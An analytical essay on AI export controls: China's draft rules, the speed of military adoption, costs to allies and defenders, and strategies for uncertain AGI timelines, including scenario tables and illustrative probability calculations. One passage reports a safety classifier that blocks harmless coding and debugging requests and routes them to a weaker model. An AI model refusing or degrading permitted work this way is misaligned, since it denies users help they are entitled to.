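Beijing has started to treat its best models as assets to protect. In the weeks before 8 July, the Commerce Ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open, The Straits Times reported. Officials also discussed treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI startups. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China.

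On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The ministries would ban exports of large models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Because these rules depend on training data, they could apply to a weak model but not to a stronger one.

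Beijing's draft covers transferring the technology or running it on foreign servers. It would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Washington did nearly the opposite in 2026 when it restricted the use of hosted models in June and, in November, repealed the only export control written for model weights. Beijing's approach makes more sense if the aim is to keep control of a model, because a developer can end a user's access to a hosted model but cannot take back weights it has transferred.

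So far Beijing has not closed off its models. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. It added that most AI technology would remain free to export. The public comment period on the draft closed on 15 November.

### How fast new abilities reach armed forces

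Anthropic claims that a government can deploy new AI abilities in "weeks, not years", including finding software flaws, autonomous targeting and coordinating drone swarms. The cyber cases of 2026 support the claim fairly well. Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to repair their browser within weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that by early June, about two months after the model's release, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The results are presumably secret, so the placement shows how quickly an agency began using AI for attacks, but not how well it worked. It also suggests that the agency needed Anthropic's help.

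The evidence for weapons is much weaker. Anthropic says China's armed forces are buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. An army that buys a model still has to build it into vehicles, test it and train troops to use it, so a purchase does not show that troops could use the model in the field within weeks. These purchases also involve Chinese models, which American limits on hosted access cannot restrict.

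Disputes between governments and AI companies can also cause delays. Bove recounts that in February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A more capable model would not have resolved that disagreement. A Chinese company would probably find it harder to refuse its government, although Ding's work suggests that China's army and industry have a poor record of sharing technology.

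A timeline of weeks therefore looks realistic for cyber operations, where an agency can run the new software on computers it already has. That timeline remains unproven for weapons that need new equipment and training.

### Costs that grow with capability

#### Allies

An ally that loses access to models that only assist workers will work somewhat more slowly, but if the models can find and exploit software flaws, it may be unable to check its own systems for weaknesses that an attacker with a similar model could find. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The Grenada Chronicle reported that President Macron of France called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, but also described the episode as a "wake-up call" about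 the dangers of AI.

European governments could not have switched to an equivalent European model. According to Nolan, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and the European Union gets more than 70% of its cloud computing from elsewhere. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years. If AGI arrives before 2030, as many company leaders expect, Europe will still depend on foreign AI when it does.

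Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford questioned whether Europe should spend heavily to close a gap of perhaps a few percentage points with American models. Her doubt makes sense for AI assistants but is less convincing for cybersecurity, where the gap between models can be much larger.

The cutoff may also make allies less willing to rely on the United States. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control could temporarily increase American leverage but later encourage allies to look elsewhere. Washington is asking these same allies to keep chips and equipment from China, and it needs their help more as the stakes rise.

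#### Defenders

Restrictions also keep defenders from using the models. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international Glasswing partners. More than a week later, Reuters reported that only some trusted American organisations had access.

When Americans fix flaws in widely used software such as Firefox, the fixes can also protect foreigners who install the updates. But a foreign bank or power company also runs its own software, which nobody in the American programme will check. The longer such a company waits for access, the closer attackers may come to having a comparable model.

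Stronger safeguards have a similar drawback. Anthropic's new classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. An engineer repairing a program may therefore get worse help because an attacker could make the same request.

#### Users who turn to Chinese models

Customers who lose an American model, or fear losing one, can download a Chinese one that no government can switch off. Axios reported that by late June China was releasing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 kept passing a customer's requests to Opus 4.8, that customer could therefore get comparable help from a free download. Developers were already turning to Chinese models for their cheaper prices, so it is hard to know how many more did so because of the June order.

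This shift would weaken American restrictions because American companies would lose revenue that could pay for research, and dangerous requests would move to models whose users can remove the safeguards. The second problem gets worse as models improve, because an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would give every user abilities that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners.

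Beijing's proposed controls could slow the shift by making foreign customers doubt that they will get the next Chinese model. These customers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind newer models.

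## Choosing restrictions when the date of AGI is unknown

Governments have to choose restrictions before anyone knows when AGI will arrive, and much of the advice they get assumes a single forecast. Anthropic plans for about 2028, while Brookings assumed that progress had stalled. Some writers therefore want policies that work tolerably well over a wide range of arrival dates.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general case against planning around a single date in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred. Even forecasters known for early dates spread their probabilities widely. Ord calculated that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after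 and 24% later still. On that forecast, a government that planned only for the likeliest term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which is another reason not to base policy on a single date.

Ord warns against two misuses of this uncertainty. A minister may pick whichever date is convenient, since experts consider all of them credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Alternatively, a government may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it will probably clear only when it is too late for anything but hasty measures.

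In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* (2025), Sullivan said that officials should plan for the "distinct possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years, but that he did not consider it certain even by 2030. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that American strategy must prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI power.

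### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, their January article in *Foreign Affairs*, turn this attitude into a method. They ask three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits for a while and stays uneven across skills?
- Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs?
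- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds. The article directly discusses export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing. For the other four, the table shows what the article's broader advice implies.

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Advice on export controls |
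|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them as far as anyone can enforce, on every layer of the chip supply chain and together with allies |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Implied: keep compute, weights and talent secure, and share access selectively with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has its own good chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Implied: perhaps use a brief lead to block others, or spend it on defence and safeguards |
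| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep them to slow China, but do not let them hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Implied: keep critical technology at home while welcoming partners |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Little benefit, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Implied: little role; make American and allied systems the world's default |

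The table shows that how easy it is to catch up matters at least as much as whether superintelligence is possible. If catching up is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman want controls in either case, though much stricter ones if superintelligence is possible. If catching up is easy, they expect less from controls either way. An official with no opinion about AGI could therefore learn a lot from evidence about how Chinese developers catch up. Chip controls keep some value as a way to buy time if those developers mainly distill American models, but almost none if they use good chips of their own.

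Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials start with a base case, the world they consider most likely, and test each policy against it. Officials should then look for ways to prevent the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by asking which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved false. The National Security Council would run these tests, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another.

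Hedging matters because the base case will probably be wrong. If the three answers are independent, an official who is 70% sure of each should give the base case only a 34% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The answers are not fully independent, since China is more likely to race if superintelligence looks close, but the chance would still be well below 70% unless the answers were very closely linked.

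Real answers also tend to fall between the categories. In October 2026 Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and credited it mostly to chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A six-month lag doesn't clearly show whether catching up is easy or hard. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question has intermediate answers and suggest assigning probabilities rather than choosing one answer.

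A larger gap in the framework is that it covers whether AI will reach superintelligence but not when, so readers cannot use it to tell whether a restriction that takes effect slowly would work in time.

### Combining forecasts with delays

In a simple model, a control helps if AGI arrives after the control takes effect and before China finds a substitute for what the control withholds. The chance that the control helps is therefore the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates.

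The numbers here are illustrative and are nobody's forecast. Take two people, one with a short timeline and one with a long one, who give these chances that AGI will have arrived:

| By the end of | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 10% |
| 2031 | 75% | 18% |
| 2032 | 80% | 20% |
| 2040 | 95% | 40% |

Suppose the United States imposes new controls at the end of 2026. Chip controls take about two years to affect Chinese models and equipment controls about five. Suppose also that China can replace the withheld chips by the end of 2032 and the withheld equipment by the end of 2040. Subtracting the earlier probability from the later one gives the chance that AGI arrives while each control matters:

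| | Period | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls help | End of 2028 to end of 2032 | 30% | 10% |
| Equipment controls help | End of 2031 to end of 2040 | 20% | 22% |
| At least one of them helps | End of 2028 to end of 2040 | 45% | 30% |
| AGI arrives before either works | To the end of 2028 | 50% | 10% |
| AGI arrives after both have lapsed, or never | After 2040 | 5% | 60% |

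The case for new chip controls depends heavily on the forecast, since they are three times as likely to help on the short timeline. The case for equipment controls hardly depends on the forecast, so on these numbers someone who expects AGI late has just as much reason to want them as someone who expects it soon. The public debate would suggest the reverse, because the people asking for tighter limits on equipment are those who expect AGI soon.

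Someone who cannot decide between the timelines can weight them equally, which gives chip controls a 20% chance of helping and equipment controls a 21% chance. Chip controls are the more likely to help only if that person thinks the short timeline is more than about 55% likely.

Under the short timeline, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before either control takes effect. Only faster measures can help in those cases, such as limits on rented compute, which work within months. If such limits took effect early in 2027 and lasted until the end of 2032, the chance that AGI would arrive while they were in place is nearly 80% under the short timeline and nearly 20% under the long one. A control that works sooner is more useful on any forecast, provided it doesn't also end sooner.

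#### Changing one assumption

Suppose China can replace the withheld equipment by the end of 2032 instead of 2040. Equipment controls then matter for only one year, and their chance of helping is 5% under the short timeline and 2% under the long one. With the 2040 date, switching from one AGI forecast to the other changed that chance by two percentage points, while moving the date to 2032 cuts it by 15 to 20. For equipment controls, knowing when China will make its own machines is therefore more useful than knowing when AGI will arrive.

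Specialists disagree about how soon China could overcome the barriers to making advanced chips. In an online discussion of *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, the post's author argued that heavy Chinese investment could partly overcome them within a decade. Erich Grunewald replied that China would probably lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for at least five more years, and plausibly well into the 2030s, and that controls could affect its access to compute even into the 2040s. He added that SMEE, a Chinese company founded 23 years earlier to build lithography machines, still had almost no market share. SMEE's slow progress is a reason to doubt that China will replace the machines by 2032, though a breakthrough elsewhere remains possible.

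### What the calculation leaves out

#### The size of the harm and the cost

A control with a 10% chance of helping may still be worth imposing if it would prevent a disaster. Roughly, a control is worth its cost if

chance that it helps × benefit if it helps > cost

Chip controls are worthwhile only if their benefit is at least 3.3 times their cost on the short timeline and 10 times on the long one. For equipment controls, the thresholds are 5 and about 4.5. Two people could agree completely about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether the controls meet these thresholds. Someone who thinks losing the lead would be a catastrophe could conclude that they meet all four, while someone who thinks AI will change the balance of power slowly might conclude that they meet none.

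The benefit may also vary with the date. Ord wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. That favors restrictions that take effect quickly. But the harm from a control can keep growing after it stops helping, as China's chip industry improves. Ord says White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls but were focused on shorter timelines. On the long timeline above, there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2032 or never. Chip controls introduced now would no longer help after 2032, and China's chip industry would be stronger.

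The calculation also treats AGI as a single moment, but a control can help before AGI arrives, by delaying a Chinese model that finds software flaws, or afterward, by limiting how many copies of an AGI system China can run. Some of what a control restricts also still gets through, so even one in force at the right time may not change much.

#### Retaliation

China can respond to new restrictions with its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*), and Sullivan noted in 2025 that China had recently used its control of rare-earth magnets to put pressure on the United States. Such retaliation hurts immediately, while an equipment control would take years to help. A government that expects AGI to arrive late therefore has more reason to avoid a trade war over equipment than the 22% in the table suggests.

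A more serious fear is that China might respond with force. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that the controls cover only the best chips and equipment, that he had seen no sign of China deciding on war, and that people who make this comparison also tend to say the controls don't work. Those two criticisms are in tension, because a country has little reason to fight over a restriction it can easily get around. But the tension disappears if the controls become much stricter or if Chinese leaders come to believe that AGI is near, so Sullivan's answer is most convincing for the controls as they were in 2025.

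#### Whether controls make China race

Sullivan and Feldman treat China's strategy as one of their three questions, but they acknowledge that American policy can change the answer. Beijing will decide whether to race partly based on how fast it thinks AI is moving and how hard it thinks catching up would be, and export controls affect the second judgement. Strict controls could keep catching up hard but also convince Beijing that it must race. This would move the United States from the second world in the table, where it leads alone, to the first, where the stakes are highest.

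Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that controls have persuaded Chinese policymakers and companies that they need to be self-sufficient in technology. That is evidence about chips more than about AGI. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases the clearest sign that it is not racing to AGI. So far, controls seem to have strengthened China's wish to make its own chips but do not seem to have started an all-out race to AGI.

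Leaving the controls loose might not prevent a race either. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If they are right, American restraint could delay a Chinese race but would not prevent one in the most important case, where the United States does reach superintelligence.

### Which choices can be reversed

When new information is likely to arrive, a choice that a government can undo is worth more than one it cannot. For most kinds of access, withholding is easier to undo than granting:

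| Choice | Can Washington undo it? | What lasts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rented compute | Yes, by granting licences | Customers who have moved to other suppliers |
| Allow rented compute | Yes, within months | Models already trained on it |
| Ban chip sales | Yes, for future sales | Buyers and software that have moved to Huawei |
| Allow chip sales | Only for future sales | The delivered chips, for as long as they run |
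| Ban equipment sales | Yes, for future sales | Chinese toolmakers that grew in the meantime |
| Allow equipment sales | Only for future sales | Factories that use the machines for many years |
| Let a developer publish its weights | No | Every downloaded copy |

This supports renting as a compromise between selling chips and refusing all access. The United States could allow rentals while AGI looked distant and stop them later. It can act quickly. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule on remote access took effect three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security filed it. But a Chinese developer would keep the models it had already trained on the rented chips.

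Restrictions also have effects that outlast them. The order that cut off foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, but Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the loss of trust in American AI will be hard to repair. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese company, Sakana, promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. But the models must have been in development before the order, so it can explain the advertising but hardly the models. Foreign customers still avoiding American models a year later would be better evidence of lasting harm.

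Planning to reverse a policy later also works less well for loosening controls than for tightening them. If Washington says openly that it will stop chip sales when AGI looks near, Chinese companies have little reason to depend on American chips. The sales then give China compute now without creating much of the dependence that was supposed to justify them.

### Triggers tied to measured ability

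A government could decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a certain level, rather than bet on a date. Sullivan suggested something close to this in 2025. He thought it was too early to write detailed AI rules, and wanted Congress and the executive branch to prepare tools they could use as the technology developed. The International Center for Law & Economics also asks for flexible export controls.

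Officials could draft a rule ending all large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies, and set up the office to enforce it, but wait for a trigger before bringing it into force. The trigger could be government testers finding that a model can complete a demanding AI research project without human help. A second trigger could loosen controls, for instance if the best models had barely improved for two years.

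Restrictions that take longer to work need earlier triggers. Suppose the danger begins at some level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen about 14 points a year. A limit on rented compute that takes three months to work needs a trigger 3.5 points below that level. Chip controls that take two years need a trigger 28 points below it, and equipment controls that take five years need one 70 points below it. If progress then doubles to 28 points a year, the trigger for chip controls gives only one year of warning instead of the necessary two. And if the dangerous level is only 20 points above today's best models, AI passed the trigger for equipment controls years ago. Triggers therefore suit fast restrictions, but governments have to decide on slow ones while the date is still unknown.

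Triggers have other problems too:

- Testers may not see the best models in time, since companies use them internally for months before release.
- A test can miss the ability that matters, such as judgement about research ideas.
- If China knows the trigger, it can stockpile chips before a cutoff. If the trigger is secret, companies and allies cannot prepare for it.
- A president may ignore a trigger that fires at an awkward moment, such as the week before a summit.

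Despite these problems, published criteria would improve on the government's approach in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models without a public explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule already lets the Commerce Secretary extend a licence requirement to more countries without writing a new rule. The Secretary can use that power in response to smuggling, not the abilities of AI models, but Congress or the bureau could create a similar trigger based on capabilities.

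### Does hedging mean doing everything badly?

Some analysts would rather commit to one view than hedge. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides people into sprinters, who expect AGI very soon, marathoners, who expect AI to spread sector by sector, and skeptics, who compare the excitement to the dot-com bubble. Webster thinks near-term American strategy should align with one of the three. If the sprinters are right, for example, the United States should go all out to build AGI. Toby Ord supports hedging but also sees a danger in it. An interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, among common mistakes. A plan chosen to limit regret in every scenario may not do much good in any of them.

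Rhodium Group expects Washington to follow a "muddled path" that mixes selling access with enforcing controls. This could be a bad compromise, because the United States would give up much of the revenue and influence from sales without securing the larger lead that comes from strict enforcement.

On the illustrative timelines, partly enforced chip controls could lose most of their benefit. Suppose smuggling and exemptions delay the effect of new controls from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031, but the controls still push China to find a substitute by the end of 2032. The chance that the controls help falls from 30% to 5% on the short timeline and from 10% to 2% on the long one. American companies lose nearly as many sales as they would without the delay, but the United States gets a fifth of the benefit or less.

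This is a strong objection to weak enforcement, but the United States could instead hedge by fully enforcing several restrictions that matter at different times: limits on rented compute for the next two years, chip controls for the years around 2030, and equipment controls for the decade after that. Each would be useful if AGI arrived in its period. The drawback is that every restriction would cost the United States money and provoke China, although AGI can arrive in only one period. A government unwilling to accept this would do better to drop one restriction entirely than to enforce all of them loosely.
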